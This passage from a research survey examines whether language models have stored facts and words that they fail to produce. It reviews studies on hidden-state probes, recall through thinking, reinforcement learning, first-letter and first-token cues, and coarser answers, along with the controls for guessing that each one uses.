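K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

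This measure is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. An external score ranks the answers using only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, such as its probability of writing the answer. An internal score can also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external one.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Ranking the candidates by probability got three pairs right, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. Ranking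 them by the model's probability of replying "True" when shown a candidate and asked if it was correct got five pairs right. A probe trained on the model's hidden states for other questions ranked all eight correctly, for a K of 1.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of "True", so these models can often label an answer as true even when they are unlikely to write it.

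On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe scored it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions. This result is more surprising when there are more distinct wrong answers, because a random score would put the right answer ahead of 10 wrong ones about 9% of the time, but ahead of 100 only about 1% of the time.

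Failing to generate the right answer also limits accuracy in practice. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

A probe can respond to something other than the fact, so a high internal score does not prove that the model has stored it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models generate answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. Ranking candidate answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as a clue, but the candidates' wording may still contain others. Calderon and colleagues propose that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is recall that depends on context. If so, a suitable prompt should get the model to give some of the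 answers that only the probe ranks first.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps models recall many facts that they store but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recover 40–65% of these facts this way. The gains are largest where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

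Some of this could be luck, because thinking may make a model's answers more varied, and one of eight attempts may then be right by accident. But luck would rarely make most of the attempts right, and the models trained to think also got most of them right more often. The Gemma models had no such training and were only told to reason step by step. They got at least one attempt right more often but most of them right less often, as one would expect from more varied guessing.

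Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking helps models recall facts, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model must be using the additional tokens for computation that does not depend on their meaning. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on the hard questions, and repetition never did as well as real thinking.

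The content of the thinking accounts for the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine.

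Related facts can also mislead, as the letters of Wason misled Koriat. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts, which could explain some of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

### Retrieval or inference

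A model that thinks before responding might work out the answer instead of retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with Oasis's first gig. The band formed in Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted early gigs by new bands. A model that knows this could reasonably guess that Oasis first played there, without having stored the fact. It could use the same knowledge to choose the Boardwalk from four options.

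Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored, but fewer than 20% of those it had not. Calderon and colleagues treat this as evidence that thinking does not work mainly by inference, which should also help with facts that the model has not stored. They acknowledge that the evidence is not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They also argue that each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning.

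*Thinking to Recall* adds two pieces of evidence. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, although there were few questions of the first kind and the estimates were imprecise. The repeated sentence is stronger evidence because it contains no premises to reason from. The model could still be inferring the answer in its hidden states, but it isn't writing out the steps. The question about Nepal shows how hard it is to separate reasoning from recall. Listing nine kings saves the model from counting, which is a kind of reasoning, but it still has to recall the tenth name.

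Reversed questions are more open to the objection. A model that cannot name Oasis when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk could list Manchester bands while thinking and recall where each one first played. Lin and colleagues observed the same process with multiple-choice options, but here the model would supply the options itself. This would close the gap between direct and reversed questions even if the model had stored the fact in only one direction.

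Thinking may also make a model more willing to answer. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models to state everything they knew about subjects from Wikipedia, and no model gave more than 35% of the facts in a reference collection. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 17.2% of them at its lowest thinking setting and 30.6% at its highest. But it returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at the lowest setting and for only 15 at the highest, so much of the gain may have come from answering about more subjects. More thinking made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Willingness should matter less in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, who left unattempted answers out of their scores.

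### What reinforcement learning recovers

If a model has stored a fact but rarely recalls it, training might improve recall without teaching the model the fact. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The models had to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and earned a reward only for a right answer. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the training could not supply the answers.

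The models' accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to their starting accuracy. On the Natural Questions dataset, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers left it at 29%.

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training to see which facts training made accessible. Among questions that the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 right answers among the samples and 6–13% of those with none. Even after 128 misses, the upper 95% bound on the probability of a right answer is about 2.3% per sample, so the model may already have been able to produce some of these answers, but only rarely. When the researchers allowed 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give right answers that they could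 already produce.

This is good evidence that the answers were available, but it has the same weakness as other tests of storage. A model may guess the right answer by chance in 256 attempts, and training may improve its guesses about questions in general. The researchers could measure these effects by including questions whose answers only became known after the models' original training.

Reinforcement learning can also improve how a model reasons when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not, by default, reason as well as they could on factual questions, and that this training can help models recall more of what they know.

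The method did not help on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions. Before training, the models in Yang and colleagues' study answered between 3.6% and 5.4% of them correctly. The researchers attribute the failure to a shortage of correct answers to reward. A reward can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives. The models may have lacked most of these facts, or they may have stored some but produced them too rarely, if at all, for this training to reinforce.

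## What a first letter or first token brings out

A first letter or sound often helps people recall a word. Two studies from late 2026 gave language models similar cues. Xia and colleagues supplied the first letter of words that models had failed to name. *On the Tip of the Tongue* supplied the first token of answers to factual questions. Both cues often brought out the right answer. But a cue also narrows the possible answers, so it could help a model guess as well as recall.

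### Words that models miss 21 times

Xia and colleagues asked six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name the words behind 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They left out proper names and definitions that gave the answer away, such as one for *abstention* that contained "abstaining". A language model paraphrased the definitions so that the tested models could not simply complete a memorised dictionary entry. It also listed the words that should count as correct. In a pilot, models named about 90% of the words that appear in a collection of film subtitles, so the researchers took two-thirds of the English words from outside that collection.

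The models missed 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words in all 21 attempts, one greedy and 20 sampled. The researchers had chosen harder words for the Chinese set.

The researchers then sorted the failures with a multiple-choice test. They showed the model the right word and three wrong ones in four different orders. A failure counted as recognised if the model chose the right word in at least three of the orders, and as unrecognised if it chose it in at most one. Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

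These ratios probably overstate how many of the words the models had stored, because a model can pick the option that best fits the definition. To see how often this happens, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that nearly fitted the definition. The models consistently chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. The decoys fitted the definition less well, which could explain part of this gap, so the gap is an upper limit on how much recognizing the particular word contributes.

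### The matched retry and the first-letter cue

In the cue test, a model that had failed on a word was shown the definition again with a hint such as "the word begins with the letter 'u'". For Chinese words, the hint gave the first character. The cue succeeded if the word appeared in at least one of 20 new samples.

Some of the missed words would have appeared in new samples even without a hint, because the model had missed them only by chance. Xia and colleagues therefore ran a matched retry, which repeated the original question without a hint and drew 20 new samples. In another condition, they gave the model a wrong first letter or character. The table shows how often the right word appeared across 5,178 failures by the six models.

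| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50.3 points in English and 29.8 in Chinese, and helped every model in both languages. The wrong cue made the right word less likely than it was with no cue, so the benefit depends on the cue being correct.

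In the "unilateralism" case, the letter *u* brought out the word in every sample, while a wrong letter or a retry without a letter never did. Yet when the researchers rejected Qwen2.5-72B's earlier answer and asked about its state, it replied that it did not know the word. Most successes were probably less consistent, since the word had to appear in only one of 20 samples to count.

The cue helped about as much when a definition fit only one word as when it didn't, so it was not just showing the model which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English failures by hand and judged that 330 of 640 definitions fit only one word. The gain was 50.5 points for those definitions and 50.1 for the rest.

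Multiple-choice results only partly predicted when the cue would work. In English, the cue brought out 62.8% of the words that models had recognised in the multiple-choice test and 49.1% of those they had not. In Chinese, the figures were 36.4% and 24.7%. Either the models had stored many words that they could not pick out from four options, or the cue often let them find a word without recalling it.

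Asking the models to reason step by step, without any cue, also helped. With five samples per word, this reasoning brought out 34.8% of the English words the models had missed, compared with 3.8% for a retry with the same number of samples. In Chinese, it brought out 7.3%, compared with 1.5%.

### Stricter tests and the Chinese results

Xia and colleagues call Chinese a boundary case because making recognition harder weakens the evidence for stored words much more in Chinese than in English. They first replaced the wrong options with the words whose definitions overlapped most with the one shown. Failures where the right word was recognised still outnumbered those where it wasn't, by 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese.

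The models also had to define each word when shown it, and Qwen2.5-72B judged the definitions from four of them. When a word counted as recognised only if the model passed both this test and the harder multiple-choice test, the ratio for these four models fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. A word still counted as unrecognised only if the model failed the multiple-choice test. When the researchers also counted words as unrecognised if the model failed the definition test or its multiple-choice result was unclear, the ratio fell to 1.7 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, which means that by this count the models recognised fewer than half of the Chinese words they had failed to produce.

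The harshest count is probably too strict, because a model can fail to define a word it knows. Llama 3.1 8B correctly defined only 78% of the Chinese words it had produced itself. But the ordinary multiple-choice test is probably too easy in Chinese, where a model can judge an unfamiliar compound by the meanings of its characters. When the right answer was missing, models consistently chose an invented two-character compound in 21–43% of cases.

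These results don't show that models find Chinese words harder to retrieve in general, because the two languages were tested with different sets of words. The Chinese definitions also came from a Taiwanese dictionary, while the word frequencies came from mainland film subtitles, so some words may have been more or less common for the models than estimated.

### Starting the answer with the right token

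*On the Tip of the Tongue* used a stronger cue, placing the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's own response and letting the model continue with greedy decoding. The model could not ignore this token the way it could ignore a hint in the question.

A model may give the right answer a low probability because it is unlikely to produce the answer's first token, even if it would almost certainly complete the answer correctly from there. Supplying the first token tests whether the model can complete the answer.

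The study tested 16 open-weight models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions drawn from trivia and web searches. It used only questions whose answers had at least two tokens, because a one-token cue would give away a one-token answer. That left about 12,000 questions per model. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched checked labels in 93% of a sample.

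Supplying the first token as a cue corrected 40–49% of errors in 13 of the models, and 22–33% in the three with the lowest accuracy. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cue corrected 46.7% of 3,058 errors but made 4.2% of the correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of errors in all but the smallest models. On another benchmark, it raised every model's accuracy in all seven languages, though it helped less in Arabic and in Russian, where the first token was often a single letter.

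Starting the response with a random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by an average of 22.7 points. In two Llama models, starting with the most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7–15 points, while starting with the right token raised it by 9–23 points on the same questions. Starting with "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference.

### How much depends on the first token

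A longer opening of the answer should help at least as much as the first token, so the researchers looked for the shortest opening that corrected each error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone was enough for more than half of the errors that any opening corrected.

The model's uncertainty about the first token, measured by entropy, also helped predict errors. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Answers with low entropy were more likely to be right, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83 depending on the model. A user can treat high entropy as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it does not show whether the model has the right answer stored.

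The rank of the right first token is a better indicator of which errors the cue can correct. When the right token was the model's second to fifth choice, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors, averaged over the 16 models. When it ranked below 1,000th, the cue still corrected 30.3%. But users cannot rely on this rank for a warning in advance, because they need the right answer to find it.

The failure may not always occur at the first token. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) selected wrong answers for which the model had given at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. About 80% of these answers began with such a token and then went wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by contrast, only 7.4% of errors began with the right token.

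Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies selected errors. Yeom and colleagues chose cases where the model was already likely to start correctly, and they counted the first token of any alternative form of the answer as correct. A high probability for "Adam" also does not show that the model favoured Adam Smith, because some of that probability could come from other people called Adam. The first token is the most useful single cue, but a model can still get the rest of the answer wrong.

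### Telling a correct start from a useful hint

Someone who has never learned which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that its name starts with *P*. *On the Tip of the Tongue* introduces a crossed-cue control to separate this kind of guessing from recognition.

They first found questions whose correct answer could not begin with any of the model's likely first tokens, meaning the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They then paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. They tried each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer, so every token was a correct cue for one question and an incorrect cue for the other. This removed the effect of tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question, such as "Leon", which often leads to "Leonardo".

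The main comparison used cases where the model had given both tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. If the cue only narrowed the range of answers, the model should continue an incorrect start as confidently as a correct one.

Llama 3.1 8B changed 74% of its answers when given the correct first token and 78% when given the incorrect one, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model recognized the correct token. However, across four models, the continuation was more confident (had lower average entropy) after the correct token than after the incorrect one on 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

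Choosing the more confident of the two continuations raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when the model was given only the correct token. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raised accuracy from 26.9% to 29.5%, compared with 35.7% for the correct token. So the models had some information about the correct token that their first-token probabilities did not reflect.

It is an unreliable guide to any single question, because the incorrect start won at least a third of the time. The control also does not rule out another explanation. "Person" is a broad type, and the first token of a footballer's name may suit a question about football better than the first token of a physicist's name, even if the model has not stored the answer. Narrower types made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B, with total confidence favouring the correct starts in 72.2% of pairs with the broad types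 and 68.8% with the narrow ones. But even narrow types cannot control for everything that makes a name plausible.

A model has difficulty using this information without the right answer to guide it. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B generate 36 answers to each question, one for each letter and digit, and choose among them by its own probabilities. The right answer was among the 36 for 64.2% of questions, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers at each step, reached 53.0%.

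When the model's own first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the median of the other characters on 82.7% of questions, but a more confident one than the model's original choice on only 39.9%. This resembles the blocking account of human recall failures, in which a strong wrong answer keeps a person from recalling the right one.

### Retrieval or a search for a word that fits

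The main objection to the cue experiments is that a model may find the right word without retrieving it from the definition. It could search the words that begin with *u* for one that fits. To do this, it must have stored the word and know roughly what it means. Retrieval also requires a learned link between the meaning and the word, which the letter helps to bring out.

A letter can have a large effect in either case. Suppose that, given a definition, a model assigns the right word a probability of 0.2% and all other words with the same first letter a combined probability of 0.1%. The right word has about a 4% chance of appearing in 20 samples. If the letter only rules out words that begin differently, the right word's probability rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67% per sample, even though its link to the definition is no stronger. The right word only had to be more probable than the other words with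 the same first letter, which might be because the model had learned the link or because few of those words fit the definition.

Language models can use letters in this way to solve crosswords. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, 2024) gave models clues from *New York Times* crosswords together with the length of each answer. GPT-4 Turbo solved 41.2% of the clues with no letters filled in and 75.8% with half the letters filled in. Llama 3 70B improved from 27.2% to 45.3%, while Mistral 7B gained only one percentage point.

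Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, built a crossword solver that searches explicitly for answers. When its models cannot solve a clue, it prompts them again with the known letters from crossing words, such as P?U?E?I?E for *pauperize*, and may add a list of matching dictionary words. It solved all seven puzzles at the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship without an error. British cryptic clues also contain wordplay that a solver can use to build the answer, so a correct answer is not evidence that the solver recalled the word from its definition.

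Xia and colleagues tried several controls for search. In one, they gave models definitions of invented words along with the first letter or character. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This is evidence against the idea that models assemble an answer letter by letter, but it doesn't rule out search, because the question asked for a real word and a search among stored words would never find an invented one. Models also did worse when given a wrong letter, but that doesn't rule out search either, since a search for words with the wrong letter would also miss the answer.

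The researchers also gave the first letters of the decoys. In English, this brought out the decoy on 14–21% of items, while the first letter of the right word brought out the right word on 53–73% of the same items. Scoring both by the same rules narrowed the gap, but the right word still appeared 2.0–2.9 times as often as the decoy. Search could explain this difference too, because the decoys fitted the definitions less well.

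The most informative comparison used only decoys that fitted about as well as the right answer. In English, the cue brought out the right word 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9%. If the models were searching by fit alone, the two rates should have been similar. The 28.9-point difference is therefore evidence that the models had learned something more specific, but it comes from only 44 definitions, and its 95% interval runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the rates were 32.0% and 30.8%, so the models showed no sign of preferring the right word.

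A search should also be easier when fewer words begin with the given letter. Xia and colleagues divided the English words into three groups by how many words share their first letter. The cue brought out 65.3% of the words in the group with the least common first letters and 56.1% in the group with the most common. The trend was weak and could be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

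The English results therefore support the view that some of the 50-point gain comes from retrieval, but they do not show how much. Decoys that fitted well appeared about a third of the time, so search could account for many successes. The right words may also have had other advantages, such as being more common or appearing more often alongside words in the definition. Xia and colleagues say that separating retrieval from search would require finding the right word in the model's internal states before giving the cue.

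On the factual questions, *On the Tip of the Tongue* compared the first-token cue with the best result the two Llama models could get from any of their own likely first tokens. Where none of those tokens could begin the right answer, the cue did about 8 points better when its token began only one answer in the dataset, 10–16 points better when 2–20 answers shared it, and almost no better when more than 20 did. If the cue worked mainly by giving the answer away, tokens that begin only one answer should have helped most. A token shared by several answers does not identify one of them, so the models must also have used the question, though they could still have used it to make an informed guess.

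The researchers also found that sampled reasoning fixed many of the errors that the cue corrected. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 reasoning attempts for 77% of these errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. Following Calderon and colleagues, the researchers treat success in reasoning as a sign that the model has stored the fact. But one success in 16 could be a lucky guess, and answers that are easy to guess with a first token may also be easy to reach by reasoning.

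Neither study ran the best test of guessing, which would ask a model about events after its training ended and supply the first token of the answer, using only answers that are names that appear in its training data. The success rate would show how often the model can produce the right name from the question and first token without having learned the fact.

### Why the letter cue failed on 300 facts

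Xia and colleagues also ran their test on 300 facts other than word meanings, and the cue hardly worked. It brought out 2.0% of the answers that models recognised but had failed to give, compared with 1.3% for a wrong cue. This seems to conflict with the large share of factual errors corrected in *On the Tip of the Tongue*.

The 2.0% does not refer to all 300 facts. It is 6 of 303 recognised failures, pooled over four models. The tests also differed in several ways:

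| | Letter cue on 300 facts | First-token cue on trivia and search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 120 capitals, 90 products of two-digit numbers, 90 chemical elements | People, places, works, dates and other facts |
| Failure | 21 misses, then recognition among four options | One wrong greedy answer |
| Cue | First character, as a hint in the prompt | First token, at the start of the response |
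| Success | Right answer in the greedy response or any of 20 samples | Right answer in one greedy response |

The first-token test included easier cases, because a model whose greedy answer is wrong may still give the right one fairly often. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, one of the model's likely first tokens could already have begun the right answer. The cue corrected 54.0% of those errors and 40.4% of the others, so near misses explain only part of its success. The letter cue worked on 62% of recognised English words in the same four models under the same strict definition of failure, so that definition cannot explain the poor result on the 300 facts.

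In English, the first token averaged three to four characters, and longer tokens brought larger gains. But a single character gave much of the benefit. Forcing Llama 3.1 8B to choose a first token beginning with the right character raised exact-match accuracy from 50.0% to 60.5%, compared with 64.9% for the full first token. The model had to choose a natural token because inserting a lone letter disrupted the way it normally splits words. With a lone letter inserted, it answered one question about George Carlin with "Gore Vidal".

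The choice of facts is the most likely explanation for the rest. Each model failed on 96–101 of the 300 facts, about as many as if it had missed nearly all the products and only a few capitals and elements. Xia and colleagues do not report the failures by type, but they also attribute the result to multiplication. A first digit is little help with a product. For 34 × 57, a model can estimate that the answer is a little under 2,000 and begins with 1, but it still has to calculate the remaining digits of 1,938. A first letter can bring out the rest of a name because the model has learned the name as a sequence.

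The 2.0% is therefore weak evidence about facts such as who wrote a book or where a band formed. A direct comparison would take ordinary factual questions that a model had missed 21 times and ask them again with a first-letter hint. A matched retry without the hint would measure how many correct answers appear anyway.

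## Whether models know attributes of an answer they cannot give

In the cue experiments, researchers supplied part of the answer and the model tried to produce the rest. In the reverse test, researchers ask for part of the answer, such as its first letter, after the model has failed to give the whole. They can also ask for an attribute, such as the answer's length or a person's nationality. Brown and McNeill asked their students for the same kind of information. A model that could not produce the word but was confident and correct about its first letter would be the closest parallel to the human case. This test could also be more useful in practice than a cue, because a researcher can ask for a first letter without knowing the answer.

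### Questions asked after a wrong answer

Xia and colleagues asked their six models such questions. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers replied that this was not the word they were looking for and asked for its best guess at the first letter "even if you cannot retrieve it". In other versions, they asked for the length, the number of syllables, or a similar-sounding word.

The researchers included the wrong answer and its rejection because, when they asked the same questions in a new conversation, the models often described a different word that also fit the definition. For example, a model that could correctly produce "adventure" guessed that the word began with *e*, which the researchers attribute to the model describing "escapade" instead. They call this problem referent drift.

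For words they could produce, models guessed the first letter correctly 34–46% of the time in a new conversation and 100% of the time when the question followed their own answer. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% shows little, because the model had just written the word and only had to copy its first letter. In new conversations, models got the first letter wrong more than half the time even for words they could produce, so a wrong letter there is weak evidence that a model has not stored the word.

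Xia and colleagues do not report how often the guesses were right for words that the models had failed to produce, the figure needed to compare them with people. They mainly used the procedure to ask models whether they felt they knew the word.

Rejecting the wrong answer may not prevent drift, because it rules out only one word. A model told that "isolationism" is wrong could then describe "nationalism" instead of "unilateralism". Asking for several attributes would help detect this. If the model guessed that the word starts with *n* and has 11 letters, both guesses would be wrong for "unilateralism" but right for "nationalism". Many of Koriat and Lieblich's students also had a different word in mind.

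### Coarser answers to factual questions

Research on factual questions has instead studied attributes by checking whether a less specific answer would have been right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of asking ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, all wrong dates in the right year.

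Yona and colleagues added less specific correct answers to 12,452 questions. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, they accepted Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. Counting the less specific answers raised the scores of two PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because the models usually gave specific answers even when these were wrong. They then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model reply with the most specific statement consistent with all of them. If the samples gave different dates in 1958, the reply would be "1958". With this method, counting the less specific answers added nearly 20 points.

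The difference was largest for obscure subjects. Accuracy on specific answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, while accuracy with coarser answers levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know something about rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that coarser answers are easier to guess, since a model can guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name.

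Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four newer models for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. They then removed detail from the answers and scored them again. For three of the models, they kept only the year of each date:

| Model | Dates correct as given | Correct when cut to the year | Share of misses with the right year |
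|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 67% |

The last column is derived from the other two. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rules, because Ellinger and Groh's reference records only the year for some historical figures, and they counted a full date as wrong in those cases. Reducing each place to its country raised accuracy from 31–44% to 59–64% in the three smaller models.

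A model that knew roughly when someone was active could narrow the birth year to a few decades but would still usually miss the exact year, so these results are good evidence that models often know part of a date. But the year is one component of the date, and the model had already stated it in its wrong answer. This differs from the case of a person who cannot recall a name but knows its first letter, because that person knows something about an answer they have not given in any form.

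Agreement among samples can also mislead. All 20 of Gemma's samples agreed that the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, but he was born in 1893. In another case, all 20 samples correctly agreed that the film director David Lean died in April 1991, even though Gemma gave the wrong day.

Later work has tried to make models choose the right level of detail themselves. Ellinger and Groh trained each model to give the most specific date or place that at least 16 of its 20 samples supported, or to say it did not know when the samples agreed on nothing. They also tried the method of Yona and colleagues on the untrained models, but it raised accuracy in only three of eight comparisons. The smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers. Ellinger and Groh describe two other studies from 2026 that apply the idea to longer texts by replacing poorly supported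 claims with less specific ones.

### What the question and the wrong answer give away

A model that gives a correct attribute may not have stored the answer, because it could have inferred the attribute some other way. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, the smallest model in Ellinger and Groh's study answered Jean Racine. After training, it gave the author's nationality as French, which was correct because the author was Voltaire. But the model could have inferred the nationality from the title, which suggests a French author, or from its own wrong answer, since Racine was also French.

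In another case, Qwen said that Paul Gross was married to Katharine Ross, who is American. After training, it answered "a Canadian actress and producer". His wife was Martha Burns, a Canadian actress. A description based on Ross would have given the wrong nationality, but Qwen could still have guessed "Canadian actress" from the question, because Gross is a Canadian actor.

Names alone can be informative enough for practical use. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts a person's nationality by having a language model recall famous people with similar names. If the model recalls none, it predicts the nationality from the name's linguistic and cultural features.

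Words have the same problem. The definition of "unilateralism" starts with "the belief that", which suggests a noun ending in *-ism*. The wrong answer, "isolationism", has 12 letters and the right one has 13, so a model could get the ending right and the length nearly right without having stored "unilateralism". The first letter is a better test here because neither the definition nor the wrong answer suggests *u*. Even so, Koriat and Lieblich found that people can sometimes guess the first letter of a word they say they do not know.

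Category is a weak test for the same reason, since a definition often states the category. According to *Before the Word*, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of words and found that the models' internal representations encoded the object's category and finer features. A representation of "a two-wheeled vehicle" could encode the category without encoding anything about the word *bicycle*. Xu and colleagues also did not sort naming failures into types, so their results do not show whether category information remains when a model has stored a word but cannot produce it.

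Ellinger and Groh corrected for some of these clues by comparing models' answers with generic ones that anyone could give from the type of question, such as "was written by an author" or "was married to someone". Depending on the model, 7–25% of answers were both correct and more specific than the generic one before training, and 32–34% were after training. The comparison mattered most for Qwen, because more than a third of its correct answers after training were no more specific than the generic ones. But "a French author" still counts as more specific than "an author", even if the model guessed the nationality from the work's title.

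*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) also corrects for clues in the rest of the material. The study tests whether models that label texts about people fill in missing facts from memory. It compares answers about a real public figure with answers about invented names, and counts only the difference as an effect of memory. The difference reached 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age bracket and 6.8 for country. The models recognised nearly all of the real people, so the study does not measure what they know after failing to answer. But the same design would work for questions a model fails to answer, since giving it invented Russian-sounding names would show how often it answers "Russia" from the name alone.

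### A baseline-corrected measure

The useful quantity is how much better a model does on an attribute than it could from the question and its own wrong answer:

excess = (attribute accuracy on failed questions) − (accuracy reachable from the question and the wrong answer)

Suppose a model fails to produce 100 words from their definitions but correctly guesses the first letter of 30 of them. If a guesser that sees only the definitions gets 12 first letters right, the model's accuracy is 18 percentage points above that baseline.

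With 100 failures, this estimate would be fairly uncertain. If the model and the guesser were both right on 8 words, the model alone would be right on 22 and the guesser alone on 4, and the 95% interval for the excess would run from about 9 to 27 points.

The wrong answers may contain further clues. If a guesser that sees both the definition and the model's wrong answer gets 16 first letters right, the excess falls to 14 points. Measuring the two sources of clues separately and adding the results could count some words twice, because both sources may point to the right letter for the same words. How much the wrong answer helps depends on the attribute. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, wrong answers seldom began with the right token, so copying their first token would rarely work. Copying the wrong answer's nationality or century would often work much better.

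The hardest part is finding a suitable guesser. It should understand the question as well as the model does, but must not have stored the answer. A simple classifier trained on the wording of questions would probably miss clues the model can use, which would make the excess too large. For facts, researchers could ask the same model about invented people, or about events after its training ended. For vocabulary, invented words would be less suitable, because their spelling has no natural connection to their meaning. A real medical term is likely to contain Greek or Latin parts that a good guesser should be able to use. Real words that the model has not stored, matched for subject and difficulty, would be a better comparison.

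Subtracting what the wrong answer reveals can remove some of the knowledge the test is meant to detect, because the wrong answer may itself come from partial knowledge of the right one. Brown and McNeill's students, for example, thought of *secant* and *sextet* while trying to recall *sextant*. The dates in the table above are an extreme case. Ellinger and Groh took the year directly from the wrong answer, so the excess over the wrong answer is zero by construction, even though the models clearly knew something about the date. Researchers should therefore report both the excess over the question alone and the stricter excess over the wrong answer, which measures only what the model knows beyond what that answer reveals.

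### Whether confidence separates stored from unstored answers

An excess of 18 points would show that the model has information about some of the missing words, but it would not show which ones. We could identify those words only if the model were more confident in the attribute when it has stored the answer than when it has not.

To test this, researchers would record the model's confidence in each first letter, either as a stated number or as the probability it assigns to that letter. They would use a separate test, such as having the model complete the original passage, to sort the answers it failed to give into stored and unstored. Suppose confidence ranked the stored answers above the unstored ones with an AUROC of 0.70.

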